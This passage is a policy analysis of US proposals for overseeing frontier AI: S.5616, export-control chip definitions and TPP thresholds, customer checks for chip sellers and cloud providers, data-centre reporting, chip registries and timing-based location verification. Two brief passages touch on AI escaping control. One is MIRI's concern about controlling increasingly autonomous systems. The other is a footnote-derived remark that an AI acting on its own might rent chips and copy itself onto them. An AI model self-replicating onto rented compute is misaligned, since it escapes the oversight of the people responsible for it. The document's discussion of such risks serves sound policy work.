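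The office couldn't easily have repaired this by regulation, since both the limit to foreign persons and the definition are in the statute. It might have told sellers to treat an obvious front company as the agent of its foreign owner, though that would have risked a lawsuit. Congress could fix the problem by adding a few words that require sellers to ask every buyer of a large number of chips who owns it. The April framework came closer to this, since it gave priority to foreign customers without exempting the rest. American companies would then have to disclose their owners and sites too, which would raise the same worries about privacy and trade secrets as any hardware register.

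### Proposals with stronger hardware powers

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, had published a much more forceful plan in the spring of 2024. According to its *Release* (2024), its model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration whose duties would include hardware monitoring. According to *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the bill, a company would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment for the AI systems of highest concern. The hardware permit would cover one particular collection of chips, so the company would have to apply again to add substantially to it. Officials would judge the application on the company's plans for vetting customers and preventing hacking and physical theft. In an emergency, the President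 could limit access to hardware for up to a year without going back to Congress. Training a system after a permit was refused could bring 10 to 25 years in prison.

An office with those powers could have stopped a company from assembling a cluster, a power S.5616 did not include. Mowshowitz supported monitoring hardware and most of the core ideas in CAIP's bill, but he was uneasy about how much discretion it gave officials. For example, they could weigh an applicant's reputation, and might use that to shut out newcomers or a company the government disliked. CAIP's next version was narrower. It exempted developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, and CAIP's summary of the hardware provisions mentions security and customer-check standards for AI data centres but no hardware permits (Center for AI Policy, 2025).

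A less intrusive alternative is a chip register. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* examined a rule requiring holders of high-end AI chips to register them and report transfers. This would track chips after their first sale, which S.5616 would not have done. According to the report, a register would probably reduce smuggling, but BIS was "severely underfunded" and Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon.

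### Reactions and fate

Supporters praised S.5616 mainly as a start. The Center for AI Policy argued in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) that the bill would add a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation". It called the requirement that hardware vendors check their customers crucial, but didn't discuss the foreign-person limit. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill a "launchpad for action next Congress", as MacKenzie reported in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*.

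Some supporters of oversight thought the senators' list of risks was too short. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI welcomed the April framework but objected that it addressed people misusing AI and not the difficulty of controlling increasingly autonomous systems. The bill kept the narrow list, so the office could have examined a model's tendency to escape control only where that created one of the five listed risks, most plausibly a cyberattack.

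Opponents of federal review made their sharpest arguments against other proposals. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called CAIP's 2024 model bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", as quoted by Mowshowitz, who thought this was a false alarm. Prior restraint means stopping speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. The objection would still apply to S.5616's power to prohibit a release, especially if the developer wanted to publish the model's weights. It is much weaker against asking a chip seller who its customer is.

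The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and AIP's bill tracker page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, records no action after the introduction. The bill died when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025, fifteen days after it was introduced. Romney left the Senate the same day. The other four sponsors stayed, but none of them appears to have reintroduced it.

The nearest Senate successor came from Josh Hawley in 2025. According to Reason (2025), his bill would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, which could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Releasing a system without complying would cost $1 million a day, the same figure as in S.5616. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". In 2026 lawmakers drafted the Great American AI Act, and Representative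 Jay Obernolte put forward the *FRONTIER Act*. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the first of these would give the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre a basis in statute. These later proposals place their main duties on model developers rather than chip sellers.

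## Which chips would a law cover?

A law that imposes duties on chip sellers needs a definition they can apply to a product before shipping it. American drafters have borrowed Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), which sort products mostly by what they are and how well they perform. Defining chips by use wouldn't work, because the seller often can't tell whether a buyer will train a model or forecast the weather. S.5616 uses four ECCNs: 3A090 for AI chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them, and the older, broader 3A001 and 4A003 for electronics and computers in general.

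### How ECCN 3A090 measures a chip

The wording of 3A090 appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). For processors, it relies on two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

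Multiplying speed by bit length stops a designer from gaining an advantage by choosing which precision to quote. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, so the product stays about the same. If the products differ, the highest one counts. The speed is the manufacturer's theoretical peak, excluding any gain from sparsity. The area includes only silicon with modern "non-planar" transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

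The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits it performs 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its TPP is the higher result, 15,832. Dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 19.4.

A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
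| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100 exceeds the first limit more than threefold. Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, to avoid all of the limits. It has the same area as the H100 but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368 and its density is 2.9, just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2.

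BIS last changed its chip rules in November 2026. The changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concern destinations, data centres and chip factories, and do not alter these limits.

The next table applies the two measures to six Nvidia products, using the company's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
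|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Outside |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 8.7 | 1,008 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | 4,707 | 7.7 | 1,008 | Outside |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but about a fifth more memory bandwidth, which neither measure counts. It is poorly suited to training, since the run of 10^26 operations that needs 32,000 H100s for 90 days would need about 215,000 H20s to finish in the same time. But a model producing text has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 is therefore much more useful for inference than its TPP suggests.

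Neither paragraph covers a chip with a TPP below 1,600, whatever its density, so a processor with a tenth of the H100's speed would be exempt. A buyer could use ten of them instead, but would lose time and power moving data between them.

### How BIS has redrawn the line

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first controls on advanced computing chips. Its original 3A090 entry covered chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia cut its link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its processing power the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. It modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800.

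A year later BIS dropped link speed as a test, as the National Law Review reported, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old text with simpler paragraphs .a and .b. BIS also added a test for performance density, which made it harder to get around the TPP limit by dividing one large chip into several small ones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* described the package as closing loopholes and noted press reports that updates would follow at least annually. Nvidia responded to the new rules with the H20 chip.

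The government restricted the H20 by letter rather than by rewriting 3A090. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that it would need a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. BIS had already started controlling high-bandwidth memory sold on its own through rules issued in December 2024, which Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) summarises. Paragraph 3A090.c covers memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package.

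In January 2025 BIS added a test for chip factories, which make chips to customers' designs and may not know how fast they will run. When a factory or packaging company exports an advanced processor, the rule presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a. The exporter can rebut this with a data sheet from a designer BIS trusts, or by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). It can estimate the number by multiplying the chip's area by the transistor density of its own production process. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence.

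BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) set a second, much higher threshold. Chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second became eligible for case-by-case review for sale to China, instead of likely refusal. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the threshold to fit existing products. The H100 qualifies too, although the 2022 and 2023 rules had kept it out of China. Exporters must have an independent American laboratory confirm each shipment's specifications, so BIS doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's figures.

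These measures can single out almost any product. A 25% import tariff that took effect the same day covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500. According to Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026), the chips must also have a minimum memory bandwidth, which GOMSA (2026) gives as 4,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 exceeds that minimum, but the H100 does not.

### What the bills would cover

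S.5616 covers every integrated circuit under 3A001 and every product under 4A003, which is far too broad for a law about AI. The official heading of 3A001 is "Electronic Items" (Bureau of Industry and Security, correction notice, 2020). The bill's limit to integrated circuits excludes the entry's batteries and capacitors, but still covers radiation-hardened chips for satellites and microwave amplifiers for radar. It also covers some analogue-to-digital converters, which turn physical signals into numbers (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Whitepaper on Semiconductor Die and Packaging*, 2013). A company selling any of these to a foreign customer would have had to run the bill's checks.

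The other broad entry, 4A003, covers fast computers of every kind. It uses Adjusted Peak Performance, a measure that BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced. The measure counts 64-bit arithmetic, at which Rubin is no faster than the H100, so it is close to useless for identifying AI hardware.

S.5616 is also too narrow. Some products that contain AI chips are classified under other ECCNs because of another feature, such as encryption. In 2023 BIS marked these products with a ".z" paragraph in nine entries. BIS's current list of AI goods, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes the encryption entries 5A002.z, 5A004.z and 5A992.z. S.5616 doesn't list any of them, so an AI server could fall outside the bill because of its security features.

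The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, fixes most of this. It replaces the two broad entries with 3A001.z and 4A003.z, and also covers any "successor or substantially similar" number.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill to tighten licensing of chip exports to China and other countries of concern, goes further and writes limits into the statute. It covers everything under 3A090 and 4A090, related or equivalent products, and any chip that meets one of these tests:

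- a TPP of 4,800
- a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, link bandwidth of 1,100, or 1,700 for the two together

The H20 still doesn't meet the first two tests, but its memory bandwidth is nearly three times the limit in the third. The bill also has a stricter "restricted" tier, which starts at a TPP of 21,000, or a density of 21 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H200 is below both. However, a data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 is restricted as soon as it meets either of the first two tests, so a company couldn't keep a new data-centre chip in the lower tier by designing it with a TPP just under 21,000.

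| Bill | ECCNs named | Limits in the bill itself | Products not meant for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.5616 (December 2024) | 3A090, 3A001, 4A090, 4A003 | None | No exclusion of its own |
| Chip Security Act, Senate (May 2025) | 3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090, 4A003.z, successors | None | No exclusion of its own |
| Chip Security Act, House draft (July 2025) | The same | None | Exempt unless "marketed" for AI data centres |
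| AI OVERWATCH Act (April 2026) | 3A090, 4A090, related numbers | TPP, density, bandwidth | Excluded unless "designed or marketed" for data centres |

All four texts refer to 3A090 as a whole, so they include the loose memory chips in paragraph .c. Read literally, the Senate's Chip Security Act would require location verification for those chips too.

The definitions in the last two bills may soon become law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, noted that a House committee had passed a later version of that bill in March. Senate Banking chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills in early December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the House's annual defence bill now included both bills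 and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Negotiators may have changed the definitions.

### Gaming cards and chips that nobody sells

Gaming cards do the same kind of arithmetic as data-centre chips, but BIS exempts the slower ones from 3A090. A product is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres and its TPP is under 4,800. Above that it stays on the list, though a licence exception may apply. The RTX 4090 exceeded the limit, so Nvidia made the slightly slower 4090 D for China. Under S.5616, a shop selling a single RTX 4090 to a customer abroad would have had to ask for ownership information. The AI OVERWATCH Act excludes gaming cards of any speed. This spares shops that task, but it relies on the maker's description of the product, and a buyer can still fill a server with gaming cards.

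The choice between "designed" and "marketed" matters for custom data-centre chips such as Google's TPUs. The Ironwood TPU performs 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 36,900, so it belongs under 3A090.a whether or not Google sells it. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) exempts exports of chips "not marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". A company that shipped its own unadvertised chips to its own foreign data centre could argue that the law didn't apply.

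S.5616's customer checks fall on sellers, so they wouldn't cover chips a company keeps for its own use, even if the bill defined chips perfectly. A domestic register built from sales records alone would miss most of Google's TPUs, which is a very large gap. It would be better to track chips at the factory, since TSMC or one of its few rivals has to make them, whoever uses them. Otherwise, the law has to put the duty on owners.

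### Limits that age, and who may change them

The 4,800 limit has not changed since 2022. Rubin performs 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is at least 140,000, about 29 times the limit. A fixed limit isn't obviously a problem for a rule meant to keep good chips from an adversary, because an H100 is still useful. It is a bigger problem for domestic oversight of frontier development, because the limit covers more ordinary products every year.

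A limit on a site's total TPP avoids the problem of chips built just under a per-chip limit, but it also becomes outdated as chips get faster. The November 2026 rule applies to foreign data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China and certain other countries. That is about 760 H100s but only 86 Rubin chips, little more than one rack. Still, exporters already have to report the total TPP of the AI goods on a licence application, so a domestic law could use the same total to exempt small sales.

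One part of 3A090 does allow for progress. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the factory test's ceiling rises from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The 2025 text gives no higher figure for 2028, presumably by mistake.)

BIS can change an ECCN quickly because export law exempts the agency from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first. The January 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication. A bill that refers to ECCNs would probably follow such changes automatically, whether they tightened or loosened the definition. S.5616 gave its new office no say in those changes. The bill provided for a review of definitions every two years, but only for AI models, and the Commerce Secretary could only recommend changes to Congress.

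ECCNs can also disappear. BIS created 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models, in January 2025 and removed it in November 2026. If BIS had moved AI chips to a new number, S.5616 would still have referred to the old one. The Chip Security Act's "successor" clause guards against this. The July 2025 House draft also lets the Commerce Secretary modify the definition, but only to limit it to products marketed for AI data centres.

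The AI OVERWATCH Act gives BIS the least discretion over which chips are covered. It fixes the formulas for TPP and density as they stood on 1 January 2026. BIS couldn't change the bill's limits until two years after the Commerce Department sends Congress a national AI strategy. Even then, it would have to consult two committees and win a majority vote of the agencies that review export licences. BIS could apparently widen the definition sooner by adding products to 3A090, since the bill covers whatever that entry covers, but removing a product from 3A090 wouldn't exempt it from the bill's own limits.

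## What could an office learn from chip sellers, cloud providers and data-centre owners?

Companies already record much of what an oversight office would want to know. Chip sellers know who bought the hardware, cloud providers know who rents it and for how long, and data-centre owners know where it runs. An office could collect this information through customer checks, facility reports or a registry that follows each chip. Cloud billing records would probably be the most useful for identifying who is training large models, and a registry would be best for detecting when chips go missing. Facility reports, as set out in S.5616, would add little to what outsiders can already see from satellite images.

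### Customer checks, compared with banking

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where American law requires them to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar checks for companies that rent out large amounts of compute. The table compares the paper's summary of banks' duties with the customer checks in the U.S. Senate's 2024 bill.

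| Step | Banks | Chip sellers and cloud providers under S.5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Run a formal identification programme | Collect name and internet address, from foreign customers only |
| Find the real owners | Identify and verify them | Collect information on ownership |
| Judge the risk | Assess it, and look harder at riskier customers | Identify customers or deals that could threaten national security |
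| Keep watching | Monitor the customer over time | No express duty |
| Report suspicions | To the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN | To the new office |
| Ask where the product will be used | No equivalent | Yes |

The bill doesn't expressly require anyone to verify customers' answers, so a seller might only record them. Egan and Heim would have providers collect proof of incorporation, directors' names and identity details for each beneficial owner, then check them against government registries. They follow FinCEN in defining a beneficial owner as anyone who substantially controls a company or owns at least 25% of it.

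S.5616's minimum list also leaves out how many chips, or how much computing time, the customer is buying. The office could add that question and would need to, because otherwise the record for a sale of one H100 would look much like the record for a sale of 10,000.

If companies gave good answers, an office could look for the warning signs that Egan and Heim list. These include funding from an unclear source, directors who work with research institutions in a country of concern, and requests for far more compute than today's leading models need. But a chip seller sees the customer only at the sale, and its record goes out of date if the chips later move.

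Banking also shows how customers and companies respond to such rules. From 1972 to 1985, regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements and most banks didn't comply. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in both reports and evasion. Customers split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called "structuring" that is now a crime.

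Others hid behind shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a Treasury rule would help, since it required American companies, starting in January 2024, to report their owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a chip seller has to find out for itself who owns an unfamiliar Delaware company.

### What cloud providers can see

A cloud provider keeps seeing its customer after the first sale, because it bills for chips by the hour. Chip-hours convert into an estimate of training compute:

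operations ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × useful operations per second for each chip

At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 69 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer crossed the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off access. For a 90-day run on 32,000 H100s, the warnings would come on days 45 and 72. The provider would usually know much earlier, since a customer must reserve that many chips in advance and negotiate the price with a sales team.

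None of this requires the provider to look at the customer's code or data, which protects privacy but means the provider can't be sure what the chips are doing. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. Egan and Heim propose inferring what the chips are used for from the type of cluster, the links between its chips and the hours used. They note that developers may use two to four times as much compute on a whole project as on the final training run, so a customer could cross the threshold without having trained a model above it.

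In 2023 they expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it, and they left inference for later work. Inference is now too large to leave out. At $2 per H100-hour, Anthropic's monthly payment of $1.25 billion for the Colossus sites would buy about 625 million chip-hours, enough for nine training runs of 10^26 operations. The total doesn't show whether Anthropic is training a model or answering its users' questions. This is a minor problem for the few well-known developers, because the office could ask them. Chip-hours would be more useful for finding a large developer the government hadn't heard of.

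Such a developer could try structuring, which means dividing its work among several providers so that each sees only a part. This would slow the work, since chips at different companies lack fast links to each other. Providers could detect this by comparing customer lists, but antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing them. Egan and Heim suggest statutory protection, or a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

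The larger gap is companies that train on their own hardware, as Google and Meta do, because they have no outside customer to check. Egan and Heim thought the scheme might extend to in-house computing but expected that to need additional legal authority.

When a provider has a customer, it can also act on what it learns, because it can stop the rental at any time, whereas a chip seller can't recall a chip. Identity checks would also make it harder for an AI system acting on its own to rent chips and copy itself onto them, a possibility Egan and Heim raise in a footnote.

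### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The Commerce Department tried to introduce customer checks for cloud providers before S.5616 existed. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposed rule of 29 January 2024 rested on President Trump's 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

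Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) describes two main duties for cloud providers. They would have to run an identification programme for their foreign customers and report any deal that might let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Both duties would cover foreign resellers of American cloud services. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the government could also use "special measures" to restrict malicious users' access to American providers.

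The duty to report training was much vaguer than the duty to identify customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* noted that the proposal left the Commerce Secretary to decide what counted as a large model. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* added that BIS would have to work out whether a model had "potential capabilities" for cyberattacks, and advised the agency to go ahead with customer identification alone. This was sensible because a provider that can't see a customer's work will struggle to predict what the resulting model could do.

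BIS doesn't appear to have issued a final version. When Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, the training reports lost their legal basis, but the 2021 order still authorized the identity checks.

### Why renting escapes a rule on sales

A rule on chip sales doesn't cover rentals, in which the owner keeps the chip while the customer sends in data and takes away a trained model. Export controls had the same gap. In January 2009 BIS concluded that its export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import H100s could therefore rent them in another country.

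Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) notes that cloud companies have based their compliance work on this understanding for nearly twenty years. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that remote access could increase China's compute by at least 60% in 2026. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that one suspected supplier is Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore.

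The Remote Access Security Act would deal with this by extending export controls to remote use. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). Announcing the Senate version, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) argued that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for such access.

BIS avoided that problem in November 2026 by regulating the chips instead of the rental. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre above the new rule's limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese and certain other customers. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings.

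A foreign data centre that later takes on such customers needs a licence for the change of use. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, those already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

To comply, exporters and data centres have to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. The rule depends on where the ultimate parent company is based, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a Delaware subsidiary, as it could have under S.5616.

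BIS also requires similar checks from chip buyers in China. Under its January 2026 policy on exports such as the H200, published in the Federal Register, recipients must run "rigorous" KYC procedures that keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. American officials would have trouble confirming that a data centre in China was doing this properly.

The November rule depends on an export or a transfer within a foreign country, so it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. Congress may go further in its annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the bill would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense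 bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

A licence for the rental itself could apply to chips in American data centres too. BIS would also learn, before the work began, who the customer was and how much compute it wanted. But licences aimed at China would give BIS no information about an American developer renting the same chips.

### Data-centre reports and the 10^20 line

S.5616 would have required location and ownership reports for any data centre with a "theoretical maximum" capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The bill counts integer or floating-point operations but doesn't specify their precision, which changes the number of chips needed to reach the threshold by a factor of four.

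| How the operations are counted | H100 speed (trillion per second) | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,300 |

The reporting threshold is usually put at about 100,000 H100s, which assumes 16-bit arithmetic. But the words "theoretical maximum" imply the lowest chip count, so a cautious owner would report at about 25,000. An owner who wanted to avoid reporting could cite 64-bit arithmetic, which raises the threshold to 2.9 million H100s, more than any site in Epoch AI's data contains. With Rubin chips at 8 bits and no sparsity, about 80 racks holding 5,700 chips would reach the threshold.

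Congress could solve this by naming a precision or by using TPP, which is nearly the same for an H100 at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. At 16-bit precision, 10^20 operations per second equals 1.6 billion TPP.

The threshold came from Biden's 2023 executive order, which relied on the Defense Production Act and also required reports of each cluster's total computing power. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and measured clusters without sparsity. This would have ruled out the lowest count in the table but still left a choice between 8 and 16 bits. Trump revoked the order before BIS had finished the rule. S.5616 kept the order's 10^20 threshold but dropped the most useful part, the reporting of total computing power.

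Without that question, the office would learn little about the biggest sites from the reports. Epoch AI already publishes the location and owner of Colossus 2 and four other sites with more than seven times the 16-bit threshold. Analysts estimate a site's power from permits and the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then use that figure to estimate the number of chips.

That last step is less reliable. By Epoch AI's own figures, a megawatt of computing equipment supports about 1,180 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 but only 790 at New Carlisle, where Amazon uses its Trainium chips. Someone who knew a site's power but not its type of chip could easily be wrong by half. An owner could settle the question by reporting the type and number of chips.

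Reports would also help reveal sites that outsiders haven't found. Epoch AI's data covers less than half of the world's AI compute, and some of the rest is probably in ordinary-looking data centres that also do other work. But S.5616 counts only machines that are "physically co-located". A company could link two campuses of 60,000 H100s each and, on the 16-bit count, report neither. Counting linked sites together, as BIS now does abroad, would close that gap.

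Neither satellite images nor a facility report can show who is using the chips. For a site with tenants, the office would have to combine the facility report with the cloud provider's records.

### A registry of chips

A registry would follow each chip by its serial number from the factory until someone destroys it. Factories and packaging companies are a natural starting point because the Bureau of Industry and Security already requires them to investigate the designers they work for. A registry could work like this:

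1. The packaging company records each finished chip's serial number and model, including chips that a designer such as Google keeps for itself.
2. The server maker links the chip to a particular server, so that later checks can start from the server's own number.
3. The first owner confirms that the server has arrived and gives its location.
4. When someone resells or moves it, both sides report. The old owner stays responsible until the new one accepts.
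5. When a chip breaks or becomes obsolete, the owner returns it to the manufacturer or sends proof of destruction from an approved recycler.

The office could then add up how much compute each company owns and spot any company that keeps buying chips but has no data centre to put them in. It would need to look closely at reports of scrapped chips, because chips do fail in service and a smuggler could report working ones as broken.

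A registry is only as accurate as its owners' reports unless someone inspects the hardware. Fortunately, inspectors don't need to look at every chip. If a fraction *f* of an owner's chips is missing and inspectors ask to see *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of an owner's chips are missing, checking 300 gives inspectors a 95% chance of discovering it, whether the owner has 100,000 chips or a million. If only 0.1% are missing, inspectors have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

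The calculation assumes that the owner can't cheat during the visit. Inspectors should therefore pick the serial numbers themselves, arrive at short notice so the owner can't borrow chips from another site, and read each number from the running chip rather than a label. They also have to visit the right owners. The first check would expose a shell company that has diverted its entire stock, but only if inspectors visit that company.

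Finding the current owners of the millions of AI chips already in use would be slow. It would be simpler to register only new chips at first, since each generation is so much faster that new chips would soon provide most of the total compute. The defence bill might create some of the necessary records. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it would require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling.

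A registry would cover the companies that cloud checks miss because they own their hardware, but it still couldn't show what anyone does with a chip.

### Costs, privacy and trade secrets

Banking is a discouraging precedent on cost. Egan and Heim cite estimates that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. The 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN $229 million, including money for 350 staff. S.5616 would have authorised a one-off $50 million, less than a quarter of FinCEN's budget, for an office that would also have had to review AI models.

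Egan and Heim reply that a compute scheme would be far smaller. They proposed a threshold equal to the compute used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. This would have affected only a handful of customers and a few large cloud companies. That is a good defence of their own plan, but not of S.5616 or the 2024 proposal, which had no minimum size for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for everyone and thorough ones above the threshold. Congress could similarly exempt small chip orders.

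Privacy is a harder problem because cloud providers compete partly on their promise not to look at customers' work. Egan and Heim expect industry to react strongly to any rule that would make providers break that promise, and they cite Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI as an example of such a conflict. They propose using only information that providers already need for billing.

But billing information can also be a trade secret. A rival who learned that a developer had reserved 100,000 chips for three months could guess the size and timing of the developer's next model. S.5616 directed the office to create procedures for protecting sensitive information but left it to work out the details. A safer design would leave a customer's usage records with the provider until that usage crossed a threshold, then limit which officials could see the records.

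The worry that central records would attract spies applies mainly to a registry. The addresses of the largest sites are already public, but a complete list of serial numbers, owners and exact locations would be much more sensitive, so the office would need to protect it more carefully.

Foreign customers could also avoid American checks by moving to providers in other countries. Egan and Heim acknowledge this and want allied countries to adopt similar rules, coordinated by a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Until such coordination exists, strict checks on foreign customers could drive business away from American cloud companies and leave the office knowing less about who is training large models abroad.

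## Can a chip show where it is and what it is doing?

A chip registry relies on owners to report honestly, and inspectors can visit only some data centres. The chips themselves could do part of the checking. A recent AI chip can already prove its identity over the internet, and the time it takes to reply can be used to calculate the farthest away it could be. Proving what a chip is computing is much harder, and the systems that would do it are mostly still proposals.

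### Timing a reply

The manufacturer stores a secret key, which is a long number, inside each H100 and each newer chip. The chip can sign messages with this key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge it. A location check combines this with "landmarks", trusted servers in known places:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
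2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied. Because the number was new, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
4. The landmark measures the round-trip time, from sending the number to receiving the signature.

The round-trip time then limits the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

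No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which would lower the limit to 1,000 kilometres, but a regulator who wants certainty should use the higher speed.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be in a data centre just across the border in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away and the Chinese mainland is farther, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out both. A reply after 40 milliseconds proves very little, because the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometres, including next door on a slow connection. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is in China.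 The regulator would get a slow reply from a smuggled chip or, more likely, none.

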